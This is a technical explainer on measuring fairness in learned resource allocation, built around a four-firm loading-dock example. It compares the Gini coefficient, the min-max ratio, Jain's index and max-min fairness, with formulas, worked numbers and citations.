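# The Gini coefficient and the min-max ratio as fairness measures in learned resource allocation

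## What does a learning system do when several agents want the same resource?

The Gini coefficient and the min-max ratio measure how unevenly something is divided among a group. Economists use the Gini coefficient to study incomes. Engineers now apply both measures to systems that learn to divide a scarce resource, such as charging power for electric cars, room in crowded airspace or time on a shared computer. These systems usually learn to optimize a total, for example by minimizing the hours of delay summed over everybody. The total doesn't show how the delay is divided, and a system can improve it by putting most of the burden on a few parties. The two measures reveal this unevenness, and a designer can build them into training.

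Suppose four firms, A, B, C and D, share one loading dock. Each sends one truck every morning, all four trucks arrive together, and the crew can unload only one at a time. The trucks wait 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours for their turn. The resource is the dock's time, the agents are the firms, and the allocation is the order in which the trucks are unloaded. An agent can be any party that receives part of a resource or bears part of a cost, such as a firm, a vehicle, a program or a person. Hours of waiting are a cost, so lower is better, and the list (2, 4, 6, 8) is the cost vector, with one number for each agent. If the firms counted pallets delivered before noon instead, they would be measuring a benefit, where higher is better. The same fairness measure can give different results for costs and benefits.

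A dispatcher could fix the order by hand, but a learning system finds it by trial, using reinforcement learning. The system has a policy, a rule that turns a situation (which trucks are here, what they carry) into an action (which truck goes next). After each action it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The standard goal, as given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. That sum is the training objective. At the dock, a designer might set the reward to minus the total hours the four trucks waited, so a morning with 20 hours of waiting scores −20. The system tries different orders and shifts its policy toward those that score better. It also has to keep trying orders that look worse, because some of them may turn out to be better. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich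 and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest method, which is to take the best action found so far most of the time and a random one now and then.

(Textbooks usually call the learner itself "the agent". At the dock the firms are the agents whether or not they learn anything, and the program that orders their trucks is the controller.)

### Why the same firm keeps waiting

The crew spends the first two hours of the morning clearing an earlier load. The trucks of A, B and C then take two hours each to unload, and D's truck, which carries heavier goods, takes three. In the order A, B, C, D, the waits are 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours, 20 in all. Each place D moves up saves D two hours of waiting but adds three to the wait of the truck it passes, so the total is 21 hours with D third, 22 with D second and 23 with D first.

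Whenever the controller tries D earlier in the queue, the score drops by one to three points, and training pushes D back to the end. This happens every morning because the trucks are always the same. Three policies compare as follows over twelve mornings.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order every day, D last | 24 | 48 | 72 | 96 | 240 |
| A, B and C take turns, D last | 48 | 48 | 48 | 96 | 240 |
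| All four take turns | 69 | 66 | 63 | 60 | 258 |

The first two policies have the same total waiting hours, so training that minimizes only that total may settle on either, although only one treats A, B and C alike. The inequality among those three could be removed without adding any waiting. Closing the gap between D and the others would add 18 hours, about 7.5 per cent, so a controller trained only on total hours will move away from a policy that closes it.

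The same pattern appears in queueing theory. *Clairvoyant* (2026), a paper on queues for language models, restates the classic result that serving the shortest job first gives the lowest average wait, provided that jobs are never interrupted and the machine never idles while work is waiting. The rule requires knowing job lengths in advance. It can also cause starvation, where a long job may wait indefinitely if short ones keep arriving. Truck D still gets unloaded each day because only three other trucks show up. These rules are hand-written, but a learner with the same objective, if it learns well, ends up behaving in much the same way.

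A learning system that maximises total reward can leave some agents with nothing. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) describes two jobs that compete for one machine, where one job earns a higher reward. A controller that maximises the total may give that job the machine permanently. An agent can also lose out because it is outnumbered. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) gives an example with three agents and two options. The first option gives one unit of benefit each to agents 1 and 2 and nothing to agent 3, and the second gives one unit to agent 3 alone. The paper uses the example to illustrate how much say each agent has in a decision, but it also applies to maximising the total. A policy that does so always picks the first option, which yields two units instead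 of one, so agent 3 never gets anything.

Air traffic gives a fairly clean example of this outside toy problems. In *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation*, Im, Delahaye and colleagues (2025) took a month of European flight data and treated each of 28 airspace sectors around Brest as an agent that could delay departures to keep its airspace under a capacity limit. Their method removed about 99 per cent of the overload, at an average delay of roughly 14.2 minutes per aircraft. They then added a step that cut total delay as far as possible without making any sector more crowded, and the average fell to 2.5 minutes. The Gini coefficient of delay across sectors, which is 0 at perfect equality and rises with inequality, went from 0.58–0.59 to 0.74–0.75. The method used optimisation rather than learning, but its second step had the same objective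 as the dock. Because the Gini coefficient measures relative shares, it can rise while every sector's delay shrinks. One could reasonably prefer the second result, in which the delay is much smaller but more unevenly split.

### Three settings

So far, one controller has learned and decided for everybody, while the firms have only supplied trucks and borne the waits. Ju and colleagues work in this setting. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) also uses a central decision-maker, but its agents learn too. Each agent learns to estimate what an action is worth to it in the long run and passes its estimates to a central arbitrator, which assigns one action to each agent. Before any correction for fairness, the arbitrator picks the combination with the highest summed value that the supply allows. Maximising a sum can go wrong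 in the same way as in the dock example, but a central arbitrator has the authority to correct the split.

In the second setting the agents learn together for a shared goal. Each firm now runs its own program, which decides when to send its truck, and all four programs receive the same reward, the negative of the total wait. Learning gets harder because it is difficult to tell which firm's choice helped when a morning goes well, and because the other programs keep changing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a program can treat the other agents as part of its surroundings only while their behavior stays fixed, so the assumption fails once they are all learning at the same time.

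A shared goal does not ensure fairness. D's program scores −20 on a morning with 20 hours of total waiting, whether its own truck waited two hours or eight. *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) reports unequal outcomes in simulations of drones that share a wireless network. Over 200 runs, the joint policy that maximised total benefit sent some drones through more congested areas, where they had slower connections and finished later, to benefit the rest. A rival training method spread benefits more evenly, but at a lower level.

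In the third setting, each agent minimizes its own cost, so D's program considers only D's truck. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) uses electric vehicle charging as its example. Each car has a target battery level and pays a price that rises with total demand, which cannot exceed a fixed supply. Such a system typically has infinitely many stable outcomes, in which no car can do better by changing its own plan alone. These outcomes divide the burden differently, so whoever picks one, such as a grid operator or a charging platform, decides who bears more of it, perhaps without noticing.

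There are intermediate cases between the last two settings. In the air traffic model, each sector counts its own overload in full and weights the other sectors' overload by a factor from 0 (pure self-interest) to 1 (full cooperation). Cheruiyot and colleagues also sort multi-agent learning into three regimes, but their centrally coordinated regime covers learners that pool what they have learned through a server, not a controller that hands out a resource.

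### What a fairness measure adds

A fairness measure reduces the cost vector to one number. People can track that number during training and compare it between policies, but the reduction loses information. If A and D swap their waits, the Gini coefficient and the min-max ratio stay the same, so they can show that some agent is at the back but not that it is D.

The result depends on what goes into the vector, and the first choice is the period it covers. On a single morning the rotating policy looks no better than the fixed one, with waits of 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours, or 2, 5, 7 and 9 on D's early days. The difference appears only in the totals over many mornings, which are 69, 66, 63 and 60 hours under the rotating policy and 24, 48, 72 and 96 under the fixed one. Fairness in every round does not guarantee fair totals either. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, show that when agents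 share computing resources repeatedly, a rule that makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible in each round can still leave large gaps in what agents receive overall, even between agents with the same average demand.

The unit matters as well, since an eight-hour wait may be long for a small delivery but tolerable for a big one. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for AI agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to finish a task and share the same servers while they do it. Some of these tasks take seconds and others hours, so raw delays would mostly reflect task length. The paper instead measures slowdown, which is the time a task takes on the shared system, including queueing, divided by the time it would take alone. At the dock, A waits two hours for a two-hour job, so its slowdown is (2 + 2) / 2 = 2. B's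 is 3, C's is 4, and D's is (8 + 3) / 3, or about 3.7, which makes C the worst-off firm rather than D. I don't think either unit is correct in general; a firm whose cargo spoils by the hour would care about hours. *Duration Aware Scheduling for ASR Serving Under Workload Drift* (2026), a paper on speech recognition services, describes a queueing rule that always serves the job with the highest slowdown next, so a long job gains priority as it waits.

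Lee and colleagues also have evidence that the conflict between fairness and efficiency is sometimes mild. They found that methods for speeding up the servers, such as keeping one agent's data in memory between its calls, can starve the agents that are waiting. Their own scheduler gives priority to agents that have fallen behind a fair share. Across their tests, it cut the worst slowdowns (the 99th percentile, adjusted for how busy the system was) by 44.4 per cent on average, while its throughput was between 91.8 and 127.4 per cent of the best existing system's.

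A designer can build a fairness measure into training as a hard constraint on inequality, which the policy must satisfy even if efficiency suffers. Alternatively, the designer can add a penalty for inequality, multiplied by a fairness weight, to the objective. An unequal policy is then still possible if it improves the rest of the objective by more than the penalty.

In *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide scarce AI usage quotas among agents that contribute data. Their formulation of the problem limits the Gini coefficient of quota per unit of contribution, so an agent that contributes more can receive more without this counting as inequality. The limit makes the problem hard to solve quickly, so the rule they run leaves it out, and they check fairness afterwards in simulation.

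*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) studies road junctions where a learned policy controls some of the vehicles and its reward includes a penalty for uneven queues. Under fixed signals, at least one approach road had average waits above 60 seconds throughout the 500 seconds of measurement. With the learned policy controlling 90 per cent of vehicles, the 99th-percentile wait fell as low as 48 seconds. The comparison with fixed signals does not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of learned control.

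## How does the Gini coefficient measure inequality in agents' costs?

The Gini coefficient adds up the gaps in cost between every pair of agents and divides the sum by a multiple of the total cost. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini developed it in the 1910s to describe how incomes vary across a population. For incomes after taxes and benefits, it ranged from about 0.25 to 0.48 across the OECD countries in 2008–09. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026) turns it into an equality score for the rewards that learning agents collect in a game, and builds a similar score for the labor they put into a public good. The coefficient behaves differently on rewards, which are a benefit, than on labor, which is a cost.

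### Three routes to the same number

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the costs of n agents. The pairwise formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The double sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, and the 2 in the denominator corrects for this. At the loading dock, where firms A, B, C and D wait 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours, the six gaps are 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 2 hours. They add up to 20, or 40 when each counts twice. The denominator is 2 × 4 firms × 20 total hours = 160, so G = 40/160 = 0.25.

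Comparing every pair gets slow for long lists, and sorting is faster. Rank the costs from lowest to highest. The cost at rank k is the larger one in k − 1 pairs and the smaller one in n − k pairs, so it enters the sum of gaps with the weight (k − 1) − (n − k) = 2k − n − 1. This gives the sorted formula:

G = Σₖ (2k − n − 1) x₍ₖ₎ / (n Σₖ x₍ₖ₎)

With four agents, the weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The weighted sum of the dock's waits is −6 − 4 + 6 + 24 = 20, and dividing it by 80 again gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

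The oldest way to find the Gini coefficient uses a curve proposed by the economist Max Lorenz. The curve ranks agents from lowest cost to highest and plots their running share of the total. At the dock, the quarter of firms with the shortest wait accounts for 10 per cent of the waiting, the first half for 30 per cent and the first three quarters for 60 per cent. If all waits were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. The area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under the dock's curve is 0.375, so the area between them is 0.125 and G = 0.25.

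Alem, Caunhye and Moreno (2021), in *Revisiting Gini for equitable humanitarian logistics*, argue that pairwise formulas may not match this original definition. When they planned where to store relief supplies for floods and landslides in the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro, the two versions led to very different decisions. But they draw the Lorenz curve by joining the points with straight lines, which makes their formula algebraically identical to the sorted formula. The decisions must differ for another reason, perhaps because of how they set up or solved the models.

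### The largest possible value

If D bore all 20 hours and the others none, the sorted formula would give 3 × 20 / 80 = 0.75, the highest possible value for four non-negative costs. The largest weight in the formula is n − 1, so the numerator can't exceed (n − 1) times the total cost, and G can't exceed (n − 1)/n. This maximum is 0.5 for two agents, 0.75 for four and 0.99 for a hundred.

When one agent has everything, the Gini coefficient is close to 1 only in large groups, though papers often give its value as exactly 1. The equality score for game rewards is supposed to be 0 when one agent takes everything, but if it is calculated as one minus the plain coefficient, it can't fall below 0.25 with four agents. Limits on inequality have the same problem. Du and colleagues let the limit on the Gini coefficient of AI quotas be any number from 0 up to but not including 1, but with two agents,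 a limit of 0.5 or more has no effect.

The usual correction multiplies the coefficient by n/(n − 1), so that a group in which one agent bears the whole cost scores exactly 1. This raises the dock's coefficient from 0.25 to 0.333. However, the corrected coefficient changes when two identical docks are combined. If eight firms wait 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8 and 8 hours, the plain coefficient stays at 0.25, but the corrected one drops from 0.333 to 0.286 although nobody's wait has changed. *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems* (Matl, Hartl and Vidal, 2016), a survey of ways to share work among drivers, lists independence from group size as a desirable property. The plain version suits comparisons between groups of different sizes, and the corrected one is easier to interpret when a group is small.

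### Which changes leave it alone

The coefficient doesn't depend on which firm waits longest, because swapping two firms' waits leaves the same six gaps. Economists call this property anonymity. Matl and colleagues warn that an anonymous measure doesn't suit agents with different needs or rights, unless someone first sets a target for each agent and measures the deviations from it.

Multiplying every cost by the same number, as when switching from hours to minutes, multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of G by that number, so G doesn't change. If the firms keep the same order for twelve mornings, each waits twelve times as long in total, and G is still 0.25. If A, B and C take turns while D stays last, G falls to 0.15. If all four take turns, G falls to 0.029.

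Moving some cost from a worse-off agent to a better-off one lowers the coefficient, as long as the move narrows the gap between them. This is the Pigou-Dalton condition. If D could hand one hour of waiting to A, the waits would be 3, 4, 6 and 7, and G would fall to 14 / 80 = 0.175. This always works because the transfer narrows the gap between the two agents' costs and never increases the sum of their distances to any third agent's cost.

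*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) reports a criticism of this condition, that a transfer between two parties can widen the gap between one of them and everyone else. If D hands an hour to C, C ends up further from A and B. Chateauneuf and Moyes therefore prefer a weaker condition based on moving cost between whole classes of agents. The Gini coefficient also meets this weaker condition.

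Both conditions compare only allocations with the same total, but at the dock the total wait changes with the order. With D first, the waits are 2, 5, 7 and 9 hours, and G is 0.25, the same as with D last, although the total wait is three hours longer.

The Gini coefficient is undefined when the total is zero, because the formula divides zero by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) handles this case by adding a small number ε to the mean in the denominator, so an all-zero list scores 0, the same as perfect equality. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) also gives an all-zero solution a coefficient of 0. In that paper, the numbers are patients' chances of being matched with a donor, so a plan that matches nobody counts as perfectly fair.

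The convention is harmless when every cost is exactly zero, since nobody is waiting, but not when costs are close to zero. If three trucks don't wait at all and the fourth waits 36 seconds (0.01 hours), G is 0.75, the worst possible score for four trucks. Adding ε = 0.1 hours to the mean lowers G to about 0.018. The size of ε determines how much such small differences count.

### Adding the same cost to everyone

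Suppose each truck also spends 100 hours on the road, and the designer counts the whole trip. The costs become 102, 104, 106 and 108. The gaps between them are unchanged, but the total is now 420, so G = 40 / 3,360, or about 0.012. In general, if the old mean is m, adding a constant c to every cost multiplies the coefficient by m / (m + c), which is 5 / 105 here.

The 100 hours of driving belong in the vector if the designer wants to compare the firms' total time. The low Gini coefficient is then reasonable, because an hour more or less at the dock matters little after four days on the road. But a designer who wants to know whether the dock treats the firms alike should leave out everything the dock doesn't control. A constant cost included by accident, such as a fixed handling time, will make any unequal policy look fairer than it is.

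A policy can also create the extra cost itself, by making all or only some of the firms wait longer. Adding two hours to the waits of A, B and C, so that the firms wait 4, 6, 8 and 8 hours, lowers G from 0.25 to 0.135 while D's wait stays the same. Training that rewards a lower coefficient can produce policies that do this.

One alternative is to drop the division by the total, which leaves the sum of pairwise differences. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2022) calls this sum the Gini deviation. It is 40 hours at the dock with or without the drive. Multiplying the coefficient by the mean, as Matl and colleagues suggest, has the same effect and is easier to read. The result is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 hours, both before and after adding 100. However, both measures depend on the unit, and doubling every wait doubles them. Tsang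 and Shehadeh find no consensus on whether absolute or relative measures are better. They suggest that absolute measures may fit better when the designer adds unfairness to the objective as a penalty, whereas either kind can serve as a limit.

### Waits or time left

Now suppose the dock is open for 20 hours, and each firm records how much of that time is left when its truck reaches the front of the queue. This is a benefit, and waits of 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours give values of 18, 16, 14 and 12. The gaps are the same as before but the total is 60, so G = 40 / 480, or 0.083, even though the waits have not changed.

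The two descriptions can also disagree about which of two mornings is fairer. Suppose that on another day the crew starts ten hours late.

| Morning | Waits (hours) | Gini of waits | Time left (hours) | Gini of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew on time | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.25 | 18, 16, 14, 12 | 0.083 |
| Crew ten hours late | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 0.083 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.25 |

The Gini coefficient of waits is a third as large on the late morning as on the on-time morning, but that of time left is three times as large. The coefficients also depend on the length of the window. With a ten-hour window, the on-time morning would score 0.25 for both waits and time left.

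Health economists have argued for years about how to measure inequality when they can count either the healthy or the sick. Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, calls the classical measures "one-sided" and derives a relative of the Gini coefficient that handles both. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, give the example of vaccination, which a report can describe by the share of children with the vaccine or the share without it. Many well-known measures rank the same populations differently depending on which share is used. Absolute measures such as the Gini deviation avoid this. The paper's own solution divides observed inequality by the largest amount possible for the given mean and bounds.

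The Gini coefficient of costs differs most from that of benefits when a single agent is left out. *Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family of measurements* (2015) calculates that G is 2/3 for the list (0, 0, 1) but 1/3 for (0, 1, 1). If the first list records costs, with one agent carrying the whole burden, the second describes the same situation in terms of who was spared. The gap widens with more agents. If one agent in a hundred waits an hour and the rest don't wait at all, the Gini coefficient of the waits is 0.99. If each agent is instead scored 1 for prompt service and 0 otherwise, the coefficient is 0.01. A designer who worries about a single neglected agent should therefore apply the coefficient to costs.

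### A limit is easier to handle than the coefficient itself

A function is convex if its value at the average of two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Convex functions are comparatively easy to minimize because any local minimum is also the global one. The Gini coefficient isn't convex. Suppose the waits at a dock are 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours on an ordinary morning, and extra crews cut every wait to one hour on another. The coefficients are 0.25 and 0, which average 0.125. The average waits over the two mornings are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 hours, and their coefficient is 0.208, which is higher than 0.125. The one-hour waits are too short to even out the longer ones much.

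A limit on the coefficient behaves better. Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai (2018), in *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization*, point out that "G is at most θ" means the same as

Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| − 2nθ Σᵢ xᵢ ≤ 0

Each absolute difference is convex, and subtracting a multiple of the total keeps the whole expression convex. So if two cost vectors stay within the limit, every weighted average of them does too. For example, the two mornings above both stay within a limit of 0.25, and so does their average. This property makes the Gini coefficient quasi-convex. Alabi and colleagues use it to minimize combinations of total cost and Gini coefficient by solving a convex problem for each of many values of θ.

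Some allocation problems are still hard. The dock can serve four trucks in only 24 different orders, and no order is halfway between two others. Alabi and colleagues get around this by letting the system choose at random among its options, so that average costs can fall anywhere in between. With a neural network, the costs also depend on the parameters in a complicated way, so the set of parameters that produce acceptable cost vectors may not be convex even when the set of those vectors is.

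### Is equality the right target?

A year before their guide, Chen and Hooker (2020) objected in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* to using any measure of equality as a stand-in for fairness. Citing the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Derek Parfit, they mainly argue that reducing inequality gives no particular priority to the people who are worst off. An equality measure can improve as much from a redistribution among millionaires as from one that helps the very poor.

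In the dock example, if D hands an hour of waiting to C, the waits become 2, 4, 7 and 7, and G falls to 0.225. If B hands an hour to A instead, the waits become 3, 3, 6 and 8, and G also falls to 0.225, although D still waits eight hours. The weights in the sorted formula rise by the same step from each rank to the next, so moving an hour down one rank always has the same effect on G. The generalised Gini function lets a designer choose other weights.

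In their guide, Chen and Hooker accept that an equality measure can be appropriate when an equal distribution is itself the main goal. That seems to fit the dock if the four firms pay the same fee. No firm then has a better claim to the front of the queue, and it is hard to say what fairness would mean other than similar waits over the month. The case for equality is weaker if one firm pays for priority or carries urgent medicine. It then helps to divide each agent's share by its claim, as Du and colleagues do when they measure quota per unit of contribution.

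Alem and colleagues say that policymakers find the Gini coefficient easy to interpret. It also responds to every agent's cost, which simpler measures don't. Matl and colleagues compare the workloads (20, 15, 10, 5) and (20, 10, 10, 10), which have the same maximum but Gini coefficients of 0.25 and 0.15. They also solved 60 small delivery problems with six measures, looking for the best compromises between total distance and equal routes. About 80 per cent of the solutions were the same for the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation, but only about 14 per cent were the same for all six measures, so switching to another measure will often change the routes that drivers get.

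## What does the min-max ratio show that the Gini coefficient hides?

The min-max ratio is the smallest cost in the vector divided by the largest. At the dock, A waits 2 hours and D waits 8, so the ratio is 2/8 = 0.25. A ratio of 1 means that all costs are equal, and a lower ratio means more inequality, whereas a higher Gini coefficient means more inequality. *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984) describes an early version from computer networking, in which Marsan and Gerla divided each user's performance on a shared channel by every other user's and took the lowest result.

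The min-max ratio limits how much the costs of any two agents can differ. If it is 0.25, no agent bears more than four times the cost of any other, however many agents there are. A designer can use linear inequalities alone to require a ratio of at least 0.5, which ensures that no cost is more than twice another. The Gini coefficient adds up the gaps over all pairs, so one agent can fare very badly without changing it much.

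Suppose 99 firms wait one hour each and the hundredth waits ten. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs differ, each by nine hours, so G = 891 / (100 × 109), or about 0.08. That is a third of the dock's coefficient, even though the hundredth firm waits ten times as long as the others and D waits only four times as long as A. The min-max ratio is 0.1. With 999 firms waiting one hour and one waiting ten, G drops to 0.009 and the ratio is still 0.1.

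A lower bound on the min-max ratio also puts an upper bound on the Gini coefficient. If the ratio is r, the Gini coefficient can't exceed (1 − √r)/(1 + √r), which is 1/3 when r is 0.25. But a low Gini coefficient doesn't guarantee a high ratio, because in a large enough group one agent can bear a hundred times the usual cost while the Gini coefficient stays tiny.

### Only two agents count

The guarantee has a drawback, because the ratio uses only the smallest and largest values. On each of the three mornings below, the shortest wait is 2 hours and the longest is 8.

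| Waits (hours) | Total | Min-max ratio | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2, 8, 8, 8 | 26 | 0.25 | 0.173 |
| 2, 2, 2, 8 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.321 |

On the second morning one firm waits less than the others, and on the third one firm waits longer. The min-max ratio is the same for both mornings, but the Gini coefficient is lower, and so fairer, on the second, even though B and C each wait six hours longer than on the third and nobody waits less.

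The Gini coefficient weights the four ranked costs by −3, −1, 1 and 3. For the range, which is the largest cost minus the smallest, Tsang and Shehadeh give the weights −1, 0, 0 and 1. The min-max ratio uses the same two agents' costs as the range but divides them instead of subtracting.

The min-max ratio shares several properties with the Gini coefficient. It stays the same if two firms swap waits, if hours are converted to minutes, or if two identical docks are combined. Like the Gini coefficient, it improves when the same amount of time is added for every firm. Including 100 hours of driving for each firm raises the dock's ratio from 0.25 to 0.94.

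A transfer between middle agents can change the Gini coefficient without changing the min-max ratio. If an hour of waiting moves from C to B, the waits become 2, 5, 5 and 8. The Gini coefficient falls to 0.225 and the ratio stays at 0.25. Matl and colleagues say that the range meets the Pigou-Dalton condition only weakly, because a transfer toward equality never worsens it but may not improve it. The same is true of the ratio.

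The min-max ratio depends only on the shortest and longest waits, so it also tends to fall as agents join, even if the allocation rule stays the same. A larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusually short or long wait.

### Agents with almost nothing

If one agent bears no cost, the ratio is 0 whatever the others bear. This is common in queues. If the crew is free when the trucks arrive, the waits are 0, 2, 4 and 6 hours, and the ratio is 0. Changing the order wouldn't raise the ratio, because some truck always goes first. If no truck waits, the ratio is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

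A designer can avoid this by adding up waits over several mornings, provided the firms take turns going first. The designer can also compare slowdowns instead of waits, since a slowdown can't fall below 1. When the crew is free, the four slowdowns are 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the ratio is 1/3.

The same problem arises when the ratio compares benefits. Du and colleagues measure AI quota per unit of contribution and set this rate to zero for any agent that contributes nothing. One such agent would force the min-max ratio to 0, but in a large group it would barely change the two measures they use, the Gini coefficient and Jain's index.

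### Variants

The simplest variant is the inverse, the largest cost divided by the smallest. It is easy to interpret, since a value of 4 at the dock means that D waits four times as long as A, but it has no upper limit. The relative range, one of the inequality measures in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021), is the gap between the largest and smallest values divided by the mean. It is 1.2, 0.92 and 1.71 for the three mornings in the table, so the middle agents do affect it, but only through the mean.

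Other variants adjust for what each agent could expect. In the computing pool that Zahedi and Freeman study, each agent contributes a fixed amount of resource, its endowment. Their weighted min-max ratio divides each agent's total benefit by its share of all endowments, and then compares the smallest result with the largest. Their normalised ratio divides by the benefit the agent would have had using only its own endowment. They warn that an agent with consistently low demand has a small weighted benefit under any rule, which lowers the weighted ratio.

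Switching between the weighted and normalised min-max ratios can reverse a ranking of allocation rules. Zahedi and Freeman compared four rules by simulating 50 agents over 500 rounds, using demand records from a Google computing cluster. A rule that favors the agents with the lowest totals so far had the best weighted ratio (0.40) but the worst normalised ratio (0.010). A rule that treats every round separately had the worst weighted ratio (0.08) but the best normalised ratio (0.018). The paper does not establish the cause of the discrepancy.

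The normalised ratios are low because the luckiest agent gained so much, not because another agent lost out. Under the round-by-round rule, every agent got at least as much as it would have had alone, so a ratio of 0.018 means that the luckiest agent typically got about 55 times what it would have had alone. When Zahedi and Freeman compared the worst-off agent with the median agent instead of the luckiest, all four rules had normalised scores between 0.83 and 0.87.

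### Max-min fairness is something else

Max-min fairness means choosing the allocation that makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it means training agents to maximize the lowest expected return among them. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) describes it as the limit of α-fairness, a family of objectives in which the number α sets how much priority worse-off agents get, from none at α = 0 to absolute priority as α grows without bound.

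When the thing being divided is a burden, such as work, max-min fairness makes the largest share as small as possible. Researchers who plan delivery routes call this "min-max", which is easy to confuse with the min-max ratio. Matl and colleagues compare the workloads (19, 19, 11, 1) and (20, 10, 10, 10), which both total 50. Max-min fairness picks the first, because its heaviest workload is 19 instead of 20. The min-max ratio is 0.05 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so by that measure the second is much fairer.

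The min-max ratio also reflects the gaps that Zahedi and Freeman found when a rule applies max-min fairness separately in each round. In their example, three agents each contribute one unit of resource per round for three rounds. Agents 1 and 2 want two units every round, while agent 3 wants nothing until the last round and then wants six. Max-min fairness gives agents 1 and 2 one and a half units each in the first two rounds, and everyone one unit in the third. The totals are 4, 4 and 1, so the ratio is 0.25. Under Zahedi and Freeman's own rule, agent 3 reclaims what it lent, so each agent ends with 3 units and the ratio is 1.

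### Jain's index and the coefficient of variation

Jain and colleagues wanted an index that works for any number of users and in any unit, stays between 0 and 1, and changes whenever anybody's allocation changes. The min-max ratio fails the last test, since it is 1/5 both for users who receive 1, 3 and 5 dollars and for users who receive 1, 4 and 5. The variance fails on units, because counting in cents multiplies it by 10,000. The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, passes on units but has no fixed upper limit. Their solution, now called Jain's index, is

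J = (Σᵢ xᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ xᵢ²) = 1 / (1 + CV²)

At the dock, J = 20² / (4 × 120) = 0.833. The index ranges from 1/n, when one agent has everything, to 1 at equality. If some agents get equal shares and the rest get nothing, it equals the fraction who get something. For example, the index is 0.1 when 10 people out of 100 get 2 dollars each and the rest get nothing.

| Values | Jain's index | Coefficient of variation |
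|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.833 | 0.447 |
| 2, 8, 8, 8 | 0.862 | 0.400 |
| 2, 2, 2, 8 | 0.645 | 0.742 |
| 99 agents at 1, one at 10 | 0.597 | 0.822 |
| 99 agents at 10, one at 1 | 0.992 | 0.090 |

Jain's index ranks the first three rows in the same order as the Gini coefficient. The fourth row is the case of the hundredth firm, where Jain's index reflects the long wait much more clearly than the Gini coefficient does. The last row reverses the numbers. If they are benefits, one agent gets a tenth of what each of the others gets, yet the index is almost perfect, because squaring gives the largest values the most influence and the neglected agent has the smallest. The min-max ratio is 0.1 in both the fourth and last rows.

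Jain and colleagues also prove that when the largest value is K times the smallest, the index is at least 4K/(K + 1)². For a min-max ratio of 0.25, the index is therefore at least 0.64, and the third morning's index is only slightly above that. A high index doesn't guarantee a high ratio, as the last row shows.

Papers on learning systems often use Jain's index anyway. Wang and Xie (2026) chose it in *FairTest* partly because it is already widely used for resource allocation among agents. It also suits training because every agent's value affects it smoothly, whereas the min-max ratio responds to small changes only in the lowest and highest values. Computing it requires no sorting, only a running sum of the values and another of their squares. *The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) uses these sums in a system where households or cyclists coordinate without a central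 controller. The agents pass the sums along a tree and use them to reduce the standard deviation of everyone's discomfort, and the same sums give Jain's index.

These measures break down when rewards are negative, as they often are in learning. For rewards of 3 and −1, Jain's index is 4/20 = 0.2, below its minimum of 0.5 for two agents with non-negative rewards, and the min-max ratio is −1/3. Jain and colleagues require non-negative values. If every reward is the negative of a cost, computing the measures on the costs avoids the problem.

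### What to report

Researchers typically compute fairness indices after the optimization is done, according to *A Family of Convex Models to Achieve Fairness through Dispersion Control* (2025), so reporting several of them takes little extra work. A useful minimum is the Gini coefficient, the min-max ratio, the total, and the identity and cost of the worst-off agent. For the three dock policies over twelve mornings, that gives:

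| Policy | Total hours | Gini coefficient | Min-max ratio | Worst-off firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order every day, D last | 240 | 0.25 | 0.25 | D, 96 hours |
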